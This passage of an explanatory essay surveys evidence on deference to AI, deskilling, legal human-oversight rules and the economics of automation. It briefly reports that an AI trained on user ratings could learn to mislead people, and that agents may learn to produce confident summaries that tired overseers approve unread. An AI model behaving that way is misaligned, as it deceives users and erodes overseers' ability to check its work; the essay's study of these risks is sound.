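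Most single steps are easy to undo. Programmers can restore an earlier version of their code, and Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of the actions its customers' agents took were irreversible, such as sending an email. Claude classified the actions, half of which were in software engineering. Undoing thousands of changes at once would be much harder if other code had come to depend on them and the engineers no longer knew how it worked. Mathematicians can withdraw a paper, and they can still work without AI. Alessandro Maria Masullo shared a 900-page draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis, written without AI, months before Alpöge's announcement. Mathematicians could still lose this ability if students stopped learning to work without AI.

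### Who chooses the problems

In several of these cases AI led the work, in the sense that it supplied the main ideas or organised the steps, but it did not set the purpose. Alpöge wanted to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and Claude had no such aim until he gave it the task. Supporting the fear that AI will direct people requires evidence about AI's purposes as well as its ability, and these cases provide much more evidence about its ability.

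There are small signs that AI is starting to help choose research questions. In August an unreleased version of Claude failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis but made progress on a related question. Anthropic describes that progress as an unintended by-product of a human request. Claude then offered to write up the findings as a paper and recommended that a human number theorist validate them. Mathematicians have always stumbled on one result while looking for another, and deciding that a result is worth publishing is a small part of choosing what to study. But two of Anthropic's mathematicians examined the work afterwards, and the company decided to announce it.

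AI can also influence which problems mathematicians pursue without choosing them. OpenAI gave the model behind its October manuscripts about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026). The model solved or made progress on 372 of them. People drew up the list, but the model's abilities determined which 9% moved forward. The Leiden Declaration, quoted by New Savanna (2026), warns that companies' involvement may favour questions that suit AI over those that matter more for understanding, and that this would put researchers without AI at a disadvantage. A young mathematician who needs results might spend years on problems the model is good at, without anyone having decided that those problems were worth pursuing.

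Software companies face the same temptation. At the company studied by He and colleagues, AI raised output by about 44% in code repositories created since 2022 but by only about 12% in older ones, and the smaller gain could have been due to chance. A manager with a target to meet has a reason to start new projects instead of repairing old ones, even if customers need the repairs. The manager could still choose differently, but that would be harder for one who asked an AI system what to build next and no longer knew enough to judge the answer.

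## Whether people still check what AI tells them, 2024–2026

A manager who no longer knows enough to judge an AI's answers, or who could judge them but doesn't bother, has lost effective control. Researchers have looked for both problems in ordinary conversations, laboratory puzzles and hospitals.

### Deference in real conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) searched for disempowerment in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic. The paper defines three kinds of disempowerment: inaccurate beliefs about reality, value judgements that are not really one's own, and actions that don't fit one's values.

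The paper's example is someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An AI might convince this person that the forest is only scrubland, which distorts a belief. It might pressure them into thinking that economic needs should come first, which distorts a value judgement. Or the person might know the facts and care about the forest but, being short of time, submit an AI-drafted comment that doesn't express their view, which distorts only the action.

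The researchers could rarely tell from transcripts what someone truly values, so they mostly measured the potential for each kind. Severe potential for distorted beliefs, as when Claude confirms a delusion, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The other two kinds were rarer, but each appeared in more than one conversation in 10,000. For a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day, 0.076% would be 76,000 conversations.

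The rates depended heavily on the subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software. Some users repeatedly asked what to say to a romantic interest, and Claude gave them the exact words, the emojis and instructions to wait three or four hours before replying. A few later told Claude they regretted sending messages that hadn't felt like their own. Signs that people had actually acted against their values appeared in 0.018% of conversations, and signs that they had adopted a false belief appeared in 0.048%. These are probably underestimates, since someone who regrets taking advice may never go back to say so.

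Another Claude model rated the conversations. More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, but that is a loose standard on a four-level scale. Severe cases are also so rare that small errors could greatly change the measured rate. If the model wrongly marked one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, those mistakes would make up about two-thirds of the 0.076%. The figures are good evidence that severe cases are uncommon, but they don't establish the exact rate.

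The researchers tracked the rate over time using more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate or severe potential became more common, especially from about June 2025, though it stayed below 10%. Personal subjects came up more often, but the rate also rose within those subjects. Users may have come to trust Claude more, or different people may have started leaving ratings. For instance, as AI makes fewer obvious mistakes, fewer people will leave ratings to complain about them, and personal conversations will make up a larger share of those rated.

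Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential, even when they seemed to have adopted a false belief, but not when they had acted on Claude's advice and regretted it. People with false beliefs usually don't know their beliefs are false, so a company that trained its AI to earn good ratings could inadvertently train it to mislead them. Sharma and colleagues tested one of the models Anthropic uses to score answers during training and found that it neither encouraged nor discouraged such answers much.

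### Cognitive surrender

Transcripts also can't show what users would have thought without AI, but experiments can. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave 359 people seven puzzles, each with an obvious but wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but most people first think it costs 10.

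Of the participants, 121 worked alone and 238 could consult ChatGPT if they wanted to. Hidden instructions made ChatGPT give the correct answer to some puzzles and the obvious wrong answer to others, at random, with a short explanation each time. The share of puzzles that people got right was:

- 45.8% when they worked alone
- 71.0% when they had access to an AI that was right
- 31.5% when they had access to an AI that was wrong

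People consulted the AI on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its correct answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. They rated their confidence at 77% on average, compared with 65% for those who worked alone, although about half of the AI's answers were wrong.

Shaw and Nave call this cognitive surrender, meaning that people adopt an AI's answer as their own with little scrutiny. They distinguish it from cognitive offloading, in which someone hands over a narrow task, such as arithmetic, but still does the reasoning. One further experiment put people under time pressure, and another paid them for correct answers and told them after each puzzle whether they were right. Both changes affected how well people did overall, but a faulty AI still made them less accurate.

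AI advice can also make people less willing to admit ignorance. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found this effect even when the advice was wrong and people had a financial reason to be accurate. The experimenters chose questions that the AI would almost always get wrong, so the effect may differ with an AI that is usually right.

### Following a better adviser

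The people in the Wharton experiment may have behaved reasonably. ChatGPT normally does well on puzzles like these, but the experimenters had secretly sabotaged it. Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a better system can be the best policy.

Their own figures support this. If people kept behaving in the same way with an AI that was right in a share p of cases, their average score in per cent would be

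71.0 × p + 31.5 × (1 − p)

People with access to the AI would have scored higher than the 45.8% that people managed alone if the AI was right more than about 36% of the time, so an AI that was right only 40% of the time would have helped them slightly. With an AI that was right 90% of the time, people would have relied on it too little. They would have scored about 67%, well below the AI itself, largely because they didn't consult it on nearly half of the puzzles.

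If people asked a better AI, one that answers 90 of 100 puzzles correctly, and overruled it as often as the participants did, they would reject about 2 of its 10 wrong answers and 6 or 7 of its 90 right ones. They would do better never to overrule it. Meehl's clinicians likewise did worse when they overruled a good formula.

How often people follow an AI is therefore a poor measure of surrender. People who justifiably rely on an AI may follow it just as often, but they have good reason to think it is better than they are at this kind of question, and some way of finding out if that changes. A doctor has both when using a formula that researchers keep testing against patients' outcomes. The participants may have had good reason to trust the AI, but they had no such way of finding out if it got worse. Their confidence did not clearly fall as it gave them more wrong answers, so they would probably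 have missed a real decline in its quality. They also had little excuse for not checking, because checking a suggested answer to the bat-and-ball puzzle takes only a few seconds.

Sharma and colleagues make a similar distinction. In their view, people who use GPS and can no longer navigate by the stars aren't disempowered, since they can still go where they want. They consider deference harmful when it leads people to believe false things or act against their own values. The case for deferring to an AI that knows more than its user is therefore strong for facts, such as what divorce law says, and much weaker for values, such as whether the user wants to stay married.

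### Whether people and AI do better together

Employers often keep a person involved in the hope of combining human and machine strengths. To test whether this works, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled the results of 106 experiments in a 2024 paper in Nature Human Behaviour. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

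The result depended on whether the person or the AI was better at the task alone. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. In identifying birds in photographs, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. A likely explanation is that people who are good at a task can also tell when the AI is wrong. Teams also tended to lose accuracy when making decisions but improve when creating something, such as a piece of writing, although few of the experiments tested this.

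Most of those experiments took place before capable chatbots were common. But people don't necessarily get better results with a better AI, as Andrew Bean and colleagues found in a later trial with 1,298 people in Britain. Participants read medical scenarios and had to work out what might be wrong and where to seek help. Language models working alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than people who used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine. Those using the models often left out important details when describing the case, and didn't always accept a correct suggestion. This is almost the opposite of accepting AI answers unchecked, and making people more sceptical of AI would not have helped.

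### What happens to skill

People may lose the skills they need to check an AI's work. The most discussed evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can help by marking suspicious spots on the screen.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined four Polish centres that introduced an AI system for colonoscopy in late 2021 and switched it on or off depending on the date. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients (226 of 795) before AI was introduced, and in 22.4% (145 of 648) of those examined without it afterwards.

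The paper suggests that the doctors had come to rely on the AI and were less focused without it. It cites an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved around the screen less when AI was helping. This explanation is plausible, but several others are possible.

In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London points out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the centres started using AI, and that tired or hurried doctors may find fewer growths. The number rose mainly because Poland had suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. Those patients may have differed from the earlier ones in ways that the study's adjustments for age and sex didn't capture.

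Osmani also doubts that doctors who averaged more than 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months. They may only have changed their habits, which would be easier to reverse. Chance could have contributed too. The largest falls were at the two centres that started with the highest detection rates, and unusually high rates tend to fall back anyway.

In a letter with the same title as the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) offer a more favourable interpretation, "skill reallocation". They argue that when a tool reliably does one part of a job, people practise that part less and attend to other parts, such as checking that they can see the whole bowel lining. They think this becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the tool is absent or wrong. Their hypothesis is reasonable, but the study did not measure whether the doctors got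 better at anything else. Budzyń and colleagues replied that they had meant to generate hypotheses rather than settle the question.

In the same study, doctors using the AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients in the months after its introduction. That was more than the 22.4% they found without it in the same months, but less than the 28.4% they had found before they ever used it. The drop from 28.4% to 25.3% could be due to chance. Still, if using AI makes doctors worse when they work without it, trials that compare their results with and without AI will exaggerate how much it helps.

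*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling in only this one study. A larger trial has since found none. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. They counted how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

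| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Once the analysis allowed for differences between patients, neither group was clearly better or worse afterwards than before. This is the best evidence so far that doctors can use AI without losing their skill.

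But the trial has limits. Its results for the experienced doctors are compatible with a fall from 28.3% to roughly 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. The less experienced doctors took almost two years to complete the trial and would normally have improved in that time, so a steady rate might hide some loss. Three of them did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest both studies could be right, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days while the Norwegians had stopped. If so, any loss of skill might be temporary. But they also cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI held steady after a hospital introduced it. On balance, AI seems unlikely to damage the skill of experienced doctors quickly and permanently.

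Even the less experienced Norwegian doctors had done at least 100 colonoscopies before the trial, but people who have AI from the start may never acquire the skill. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) found that generative AI reduced the time students spent on maths problems and the knowledge they retained. It contrasts this with calculators and spreadsheets, which made narrow tasks faster without a similar loss, presumably because students still had to work out what to calculate.

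The design of the AI makes a difference. In an experiment with nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave some an ordinary chatbot for maths practice, others a version that offered hints instead of answers, and the rest no AI. When the students later took an exam on their own, those who had used the ordinary chatbot did 17% worse than those who had practised without AI. Those who had received hints did about as well as the group without AI.

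### The law's human in the loop

Legislators often deal with these problems by requiring a human in the loop, a person who must approve an automated decision or can overrule it. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act is the most prominent example. It covers systems that the Act classes as high-risk, including those that banks use to judge whether people are creditworthy, so the imaginary loan officer's AI would probably count. Companies must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to:

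- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the system's output correctly
- ignore, overrule or reverse that output
- stop the system safely

For some systems that identify people by their faces or other physical features, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for areas such as border control. Under another article, organisations that use high-risk systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

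These duties were due to take effect in August 2026, but an amendment that came into force that July postponed them, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses the Act lists, such as credit and hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices.

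Article 14 is better than a simple rule that a human must sign, because most of its list describes effective control. Its weakness is that it concerns what overseers can do, and people often fail to do what they can. The Wharton participants, for example, could have rejected every wrong answer. Skitka's experiments with students showed that awareness of automation bias is also a weak remedy. In a Volvo experiment mentioned in a Financial Times column in The Straits Times, almost 30% of people let a partly self-driving car crash into an object on the road.

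The legal scholar Ben Green made a broader criticism in "The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms" (2022), which examined 41 such policies. Green argued that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies require, because they are bad at judging how accurate an algorithm is and at deciding when to overrule it. He also argued that the policies make matters worse by creating a false sense of security. An agency can adopt a flawed algorithm because a human will supervise it, then blame that person when the algorithm goes wrong.

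Green proposes that before an agency adopts an algorithm, it should have to justify using one and show evidence that any human oversight it relies on works. The public or its representatives would then review that justification. The demand for evidence seems right, and the bank's planted errors are one way to meet it. If an overseer catches only 5% of them, the bank shouldn't present that person as a safeguard. But removing the overseer would not necessarily be an improvement. Someone whose application the AI has refused may have relevant circumstances that are missing from the AI's data, and needs to be able to explain them to a person who can change the decision. An overseer can be useful for this even if they are bad at spotting errors in a long queue of routine files.

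### Deliberate friction

Margaret Mitchell proposes designing work so that people have to think. She told CBS News that technology companies generally want their systems to be frictionless. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that this lack of friction is particularly dangerous with AI agents, which keep asking users to approve their actions until the users stop reading what they approve. They also describe a possible vicious circle in which developers treat a tired user's approval as a sign of success and train the agent on it, and the agent learns to produce confident summaries that are easy to approve.

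They propose several kinds of "strategic friction":

- Users record their own decision before they see the AI's.
- Users choose whether and when to see the AI's answer at all.
- At important moments, the system asks a question such as what evidence would change the user's mind.
- Before a step with serious consequences, the agent stops until the user has verified it, and may offer several options instead of one recommendation.

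Employers would add breaks, regular practice without AI and planted errors, and would rest or retrain people who missed too many.

The first measure should work well against the problem that Shaw and Nave found, because nobody can adopt an AI's answer before seeing it. But if the loan officer had to judge all 1,000 files before seeing the AI's recommendations, the bank would lose most of the time the AI saves. It could instead pick 100 files a month at random for the officer to decide first. This would keep the officer in practice and show how often the officer and the AI disagreed, with a tenth of the extra work. It would not directly protect the other 900 applicants, and the bank would still have to find out whether the officer or the AI was right when they disagreed.

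Vaccaro and colleagues' results suggest another limit to friction, which encourages people to rely on their own judgement and so helps only if that judgement is good. In a task like spotting fake reviews, where the AI is much better than the people checking it, people who think more independently could make more mistakes.

Mitchell and colleagues discuss several objections, including that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine gives users a document to evaluate, whereas users of an agent are expected to authorise actions in the middle of a long plan, which is much harder to follow. This is a good answer about attention, but their slogan that "oversight degrades the overseer" overstates the evidence on skill, since the Norwegian doctors showed no clear loss.

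Users may dislike systems that discourage overreliance, and tracking how carefully people review AI output is a form of workplace surveillance. An employer could use the data to judge staff, who would then have a reason to look careful, for example by leaving a file open longer without reading it.

Deliberate friction also conflicts with how many employers measure work. Mitchell and colleagues want employers to drop targets that discourage scrutiny, such as maximising output. The software company that told its engineers to double their pull requests set such a target, and its reviewers could not keep up.

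## Whether AI will make human work worthless, 1930–2026

An employer whose human reviewers can't keep up with AI may start to question why it needs people. Long before AI existed, economists worried that machines would make workers unnecessary, and those who predicted permanent mass unemployment have been wrong so far.

### From Keynes to the horses

In 1930, as the Depression set in, the British economist John Maynard Keynes wrote about "technological unemployment", which happens when people find ways to save labour faster than they find new uses for it. He thought it would be temporary, and predicted that within a hundred years living standards in rich countries would be four to eight times higher and people would need to work only about 15 hours a week. Living standards have risen roughly as he predicted, but people still work far more than 15 hours a week.

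In March 1964 a group of American academics and activists sent President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum called "The Triple Revolution". One of the three revolutions was "cybernation", the combination of computers and automatic machinery, which they said would produce almost unlimited goods with less and less human labour. They proposed that the government guarantee everyone an income, since jobs would no longer provide one. US unemployment fell from a little over 5% at the time to 3.5% in 1969.

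Wassily Leontief, a Nobel laureate in economics, gave a better explanation of why the problem might have been delayed. In *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?* (1979), he argued that shorter working hours had offset much of the effect of earlier machines on employment. The average week in American manufacturing fell from 67 hours in 1870 to 42 in the mid-1940s. But it was still 41.8 hours in 1977, so he expected further automation to put people out of work instead of giving them more leisure.

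Leontief compared workers with horses in a 1983 chapter that the blog Fabius Maximus (2015) reprints. He wrote that farmers could have put off buying tractors for a while by feeding their horses less, but tractors kept improving and horses need food. Workers can likewise delay their replacement by accepting lower wages, but only until the wages are too low to live on.

The number of horses and mules on American farms fell from almost 26 million in 1920 to less than 3.4 million in 1958, a drop of 87%, according to *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms* (Csorba, 1959). About two-thirds of the farms that still worked horses or mules in 1956 used them on fewer than ten days that year.

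### Why the warnings failed

American unemployment rose above 10% in 1982, which seemed to support Leontief. It has not been as high since, except for a few months during the 2020 pandemic.

The usual explanation is that the amount of work is not fixed. When machines make something cheaper, people buy more of it or spend the savings on something else, which creates new tasks. Machines could not do many of those tasks, so employers needed people. The economist David Autor and colleagues estimated that about 60% of American workers in 2018 did kinds of work that did not exist as jobs in 1940.

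Horses also gained new tasks for a long time. *Learning (more) from horse employment history*, an essay on Leontief's comparison, describes how the number of daily coaches between Liverpool and Manchester fell from 29 in 1830 to one in 1833, after the railway opened. But trains brought more goods and passengers to stations, and horses had to take them the rest of the way. The number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901. Horses later lost this work to lorries, which, unlike trains, could reach the customer's door.

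The same could happen to people if AI can do the new tasks too. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, argue that a new job is mostly a new combination of old mental tasks. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do every task people can.) Their example is prompt engineering, which means writing instructions for AI. It involves deciding what result to aim for, writing a request, reading the output and judging whether to try again. If AI can already do each of these, it can do the new job as soon as the job exists. New jobs would therefore protect workers only if they included tasks that AI couldn't do or that people didn't want it to do.

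The record since 1930 is good evidence about machines that can do some human tasks, but it offers little evidence about machines that can do all of them. It is also a reason to be careful about claims that AI is different, because people have often said the same of earlier machines. Leontief wrote in 1982 that past experience was no longer a reliable guide because computers were taking over mental work (quoted in Conversable Economist, 2016). More than 40 years later, most working-age adults in rich countries still have jobs.

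### Comparative advantage and the 50-cent hour

Some economists reply that people would have useful work even if AI were better at everything, because of comparative advantage, the principle that everyone gains when each party does what it is relatively best at.

A hypothetical accounting firm has one accountant and one AI system, and computing power is so scarce that the firm can't get any more. In an hour, the AI can prepare 10 tax returns or answer 20 client letters, while the accountant can prepare 1 return or answer 10 letters. The firm has plenty of letters to answer, and it can sell every return it prepares, at $30 each.

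The accountant answers letters half as fast as the AI and prepares tax returns a tenth as fast. If the accountant spends an hour answering 10 letters, the AI has half an hour to prepare 5 more returns, worth $150 in total. The firm therefore gains by employing the accountant at any wage below $150 an hour.

Now suppose that computing power becomes plentiful, and the firm can rent as many copies of the AI as it likes for $1 an hour. The most it will pay the accountant for an hour's work is

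AI hours needed to replace the work × price of an AI hour = 0.5 × $1 = $0.50

The accountant is still relatively better at letters, and they are still the best use of the accountant's time, since a tax return now saves the firm only 10 cents. But the wage for this work can't stay far above $0.50 unless clients will pay extra for a human or the law requires one. A person will always have a comparative advantage in something, but that work may not pay enough to live on. Likewise, a horse was not worth keeping if it saved a farmer less than its upkeep cost.

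AI could soften the fall in wages by making many goods cheaper, so that $0.50 would buy more than it does now. Horses also became cheaper to feed when the price of hay halved between 1910 and 1930, but farmers still got rid of them. Rent might not fall, since AI can't make more land in London.

Computing power might also stay expensive. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸ operations per second, and that all the world's computers together could perform about 10²¹, enough to replace only 1,000 to 100,000 brains. If AI needed as much computation as a brain does, human work would be safe for a long time. But AI already needs far less for many tasks, including answering letters, so the estimate is most reassuring about work that is unusually hard for computers.

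### What happens to wages under full automation

In Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh's model, all work consists of tasks of varying complexity. Machines can do every task below a certain level, and that level rises over time. At first, automation raises wages because workers have more machinery to work with. Later it lowers wages because displaced workers crowd into the few remaining tasks.

Wages can collapse before machines can do everything. In the model, they hit bottom when

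share of tasks that machines can do = K / (K + L)

where K is the amount of machinery and L the amount of labour, in units that do equal work. The model starts with 4.6 units of machinery for each unit of labour, so if nobody built any more, the collapse would be complete when machines could do 82% of tasks. From then on there is too little purely human work to go round, and a worker earns only what a machine would cost. With the paper's starting figures, the wage falls from about 1.4 units of output to 0.5, or by nearly two-thirds. Building more machinery raises the threshold, which is why Korinek and Suh describe a race between automation and investment. They simulate four versions of it:

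- Machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year. Wages rise more or less in line with output, which grows by about 2% a year.
- Machines can do everything within 20 years. Wages rise slightly and then collapse, while output eventually grows by 18% a year.
- Machines can do everything within five years, and wages collapse after about three.
- Machines take over many tasks quickly, but a long tail of hard tasks remains. Wages collapse and then start to recover around year nine, as investment catches up.

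In the last version, people's work loses most of its market value for several years and then regains it. A wage collapse by itself would therefore be poor evidence that human work had become permanently worthless.

Pascual Restrepo, an economist at Yale, sounds more optimistic. In his model, AI eventually does all the work that the economy needs more of to keep growing, such as producing energy. People may keep some work that growth doesn't depend on, such as hospitality and live performance. Nobody can earn more than it would cost to have computers do the same work, a general version of the 50-cent limit. As computing power grows, the share of national income that goes to workers shrinks towards zero. But Restrepo argues that total wages would be at least as high as before AGI, because people could always set up a zone without it and carry on as they did before.

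The two models reach incompatible conclusions about today's workers because they start from different economies. Restrepo's comparison starts from an economy with no computing power. Korinek and Suh start with workers whose wages are already high because machines can't run without them, and who lose that advantage once machines can. People who left for an AGI-free zone today would want to take computers, factories and farmland with them, but the owners might earn more by leaving these in the AGI economy. Restrepo accepts that his argument fails if output depends on other scarce resources, although he expects any loss to workers to be limited. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) make the stronger argument in *Discussion*, a published reply, where they call the benefit to workers "much less assured", partly because it is unclear that moving from today's partial automation to full automation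 would help them.

Neither model implies that society would be poor. Korinek and Suh find that wages could recover and keep rising if AI sped up research enough, though a shortage of minerals or energy would work against this. They also find that a government could keep wages growing by slowing automation, but that the economy would eventually lose almost all of the output it could have had. Letting the machines work and taxing their owners would sacrifice much less output, provided that people whose work was no longer needed still had the political influence to insist on the tax.

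### Reasons human work might last

The most durable protection for human work is probably that people sometimes want a human to do it. Equitable Growth's *Labor in the Second Machine Age* quotes Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee, who think Leontief overlooked how social people are. Thompson and colleagues give the example of athletes, whom spectators pay to see struggle. Restrepo's limit on wages does not apply to such work, because no amount of computing power can replace the person doing it.

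This demand would not have to be very large. Suppose an economy produces 100 units of output and pays 60 of them in wages. If AI raised output to 1,000, total wages would stay at 60 if people spent just 6% of that output on human work. How widely the money would spread would depend on the kind of work, since millions of people can watch the same few chess grandmasters, while a waiter serves one room.

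Restrepo doubts that the preference for humans is as strong as people suppose. He asks whether anyone would refuse a better AI doctor for a sick child because it lacked the human touch. Few parents would, but medicine is an easy case for his argument because patients mainly want to get well. At a funeral, a mourner may care that the priest is human and will also die one day.

Physical work may also last longer than office work. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) builds on Hans Moravec's observation that some things that are easy for people, such as moving about, are hard for machines. It shows that if even one essential physical task is impossible to automate, human labour can remain necessary however much computing power there is. Nobody has identified such a task. If automating the task is possible but takes a great deal of computing power, people keep it only while computing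 power is limited.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) proposes that checking AI agents' work will be the lasting bottleneck, because agents that nobody verifies will produce work that looks valuable but isn't. The software company with too few reviewers had this problem. But the need for checking supports human employment only if people are good at it, and in many experiments they weren't. Employers also don't need many people to check work when a reliable automatic check exists, such as Lean for proofs.

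Other writers expect change to be slow. In "AI as Normal Technology" (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish between inventing an AI method, building useful products with it, and getting people to adopt them. Adoption can only go as fast as organisations change. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because their owners had to rearrange the buildings and the work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades too, and think that more and more jobs will consist of specifying what AI should do and supervising it.

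Their argument fits the finding that AI raised coding activity far more than software releases. It fits less well with the company that He and colleagues studied, where most code changes involved AI within a year. But software is easy to change, and a hospital would probably take longer to adopt AI. Cost can also delay adoption. Thompson and colleagues cite an analysis of tasks that computer vision could already do. It found that people would remain cheaper for many of these tasks for decades, even if the cost of automation halved every year. But a general model that one supplier sells to thousands of firms may spread much faster than vision systems that each firm has to adapt.

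Laws can also reserve work for people. In 2025, Illinois barred companies from offering AI therapy without a licensed professional. Korinek and Suh call work that society chooses to keep human "nostalgic jobs", and suggest priests, judges and lawmakers. They find that enough of these jobs could keep wages growing even after machines can do everything. They also repeat a warning from Korinek's earlier work that human judges might be hard to justify if AI judges became clearly fairer, though Weizenbaum would have kept human judges even then.

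Slow adoption and expensive computing power only delay the replacement of human workers. If AI became both better and cheaper than people, only a lasting preference for people, or a law that voters kept supporting, would protect human work.

### Jobs so far

Most Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs, but it has not visibly done so yet. The clearest warning sign is in the hiring of young people. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) examined payroll records covering millions of American workers up to June 2026 and found no evidence of widespread job loss. But employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment of workers the same age in less exposed occupations. Experienced workers showed no such gap.

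Employers caused the gap mainly by hiring fewer young people, not by dismissing them. The declines were concentrated in occupations where AI mostly replaces human tasks, while employment was steady or growing in those where it mostly helps workers. One would expect this pattern if AI were responsible, and it remained when the researchers excluded technology firms. They still don't claim that AI caused the gap. It shrinks when they allow for education, some of the trends began before generative AI, and national surveys show a weaker pattern.

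One of those surveys is the Current Population Survey, the source of the official unemployment rate. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) used it to study graduates aged 22 to 25 in June, July and August 2026, when a new class was looking for work. Their unemployment rate did not jump compared with earlier summers, or rise significantly compared with that of older graduates or young people without degrees. The official rate leaves out graduates who want a job but aren't actively looking. Including them added nearly two percentage points, but this broader rate did not rise significantly either.

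Both studies can be right. A graduate who can't find work as a programmer and takes a job in a shop isn't counted in the exposed occupations, but isn't unemployed either. The survey also reaches relatively few recent graduates each month, so it could miss a modest rise in their unemployment.

Results from France are similar to the payroll study's. In *Generative AI*, an October 2026 article for the Banque de France, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022. Fewer contracts were ending too, and firms that used AI intensively did not differ significantly from others in total employment.

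A weak job market may explain more of the recent rise in unemployment among young Americans than AI does. Researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis studied 18- to 24-year-olds between April 2023 and late 2025, and attributed 2.9 percentage points of the rise to a shortage of openings and 1.1 to a shift towards jobs that need AI skills, according to Entrepreneur's *Everyone Blames AI for the Gen Z Job Crisis*. Higher Ed Dive's *The economy is shutting young adults out of career-entry jobs, analysis finds* explains that the researchers measured which skills employers asked for in advertisements, not whether firms were automating work. The 1.1 points are therefore not a count of jobs that AI took over.

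Evidence on productivity is harder to interpret, because people often feel faster even when their employer doesn't produce much more. *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026) draws on Anthropic's earlier interviews with Claude users. Claude scored their answers about productivity at an average of 5.1 on a seven-point scale, which Anthropic describes as "substantially more productive". Those who reported the largest gains in speed were also among the most worried about their jobs.

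All this suggests that AI is making some careers harder to start, but it is much weaker evidence that human work is becoming worthless. A hiring slowdown could still do lasting damage, because firms that stop training beginners may later lack experienced people who can check what AI does. Bainbridge had the same worry about automated plants.

### Losing a job, bargaining power or a purpose

Unemployment figures would not show some of what people fear. A worker can keep a job and still lose bargaining power, the ability to get better pay or conditions by threatening to leave. If AI could do an accountant's work for $0.50 an hour, the employer might keep the accountant on for a while but refuse every request for a pay rise.

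In the payroll study, employers have so far adjusted by changing whom they hire rather than what they pay, but workers bargain over more than pay. One software developer told Anthropic that managers began assigning harder and harder work once AI arrived. Among interviewees who mentioned who gained from their higher productivity, 10% said employers or clients were asking for more work and getting it. About 80% of senior professionals said they benefited personally, compared with 60% of people early in their careers. People with the least bargaining power seem to keep less of the gain, though these figures come from passing remarks in interviews about other things.

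Money could make up for lost wages but might not replace a sense of purpose. Restrepo observes that if half of all workers stopped working today, the economy would collapse, whereas after AGI "we would not be missed". Leontief was less worried about idleness. He pointed out that the upper classes of Victorian England had managed without jobs, and that some hunted while others went into politics or wrote great poetry.

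A 1930s study of Marienthal, an Austrian village, was bleaker. The sociologist Marie Jahoda and her colleagues found that after the textile mill closed, unemployed villagers borrowed fewer library books and walked more slowly down the street. But the villagers were poor and lived in a society that expected them to work, while the Victorian rich had money, status and servants. Neither group is much like a prosperous population in which nobody needs a job. Retired people on good pensions may be a better comparison. Many of them are content and matter a great deal to their families, even though the economy does not depend on them.

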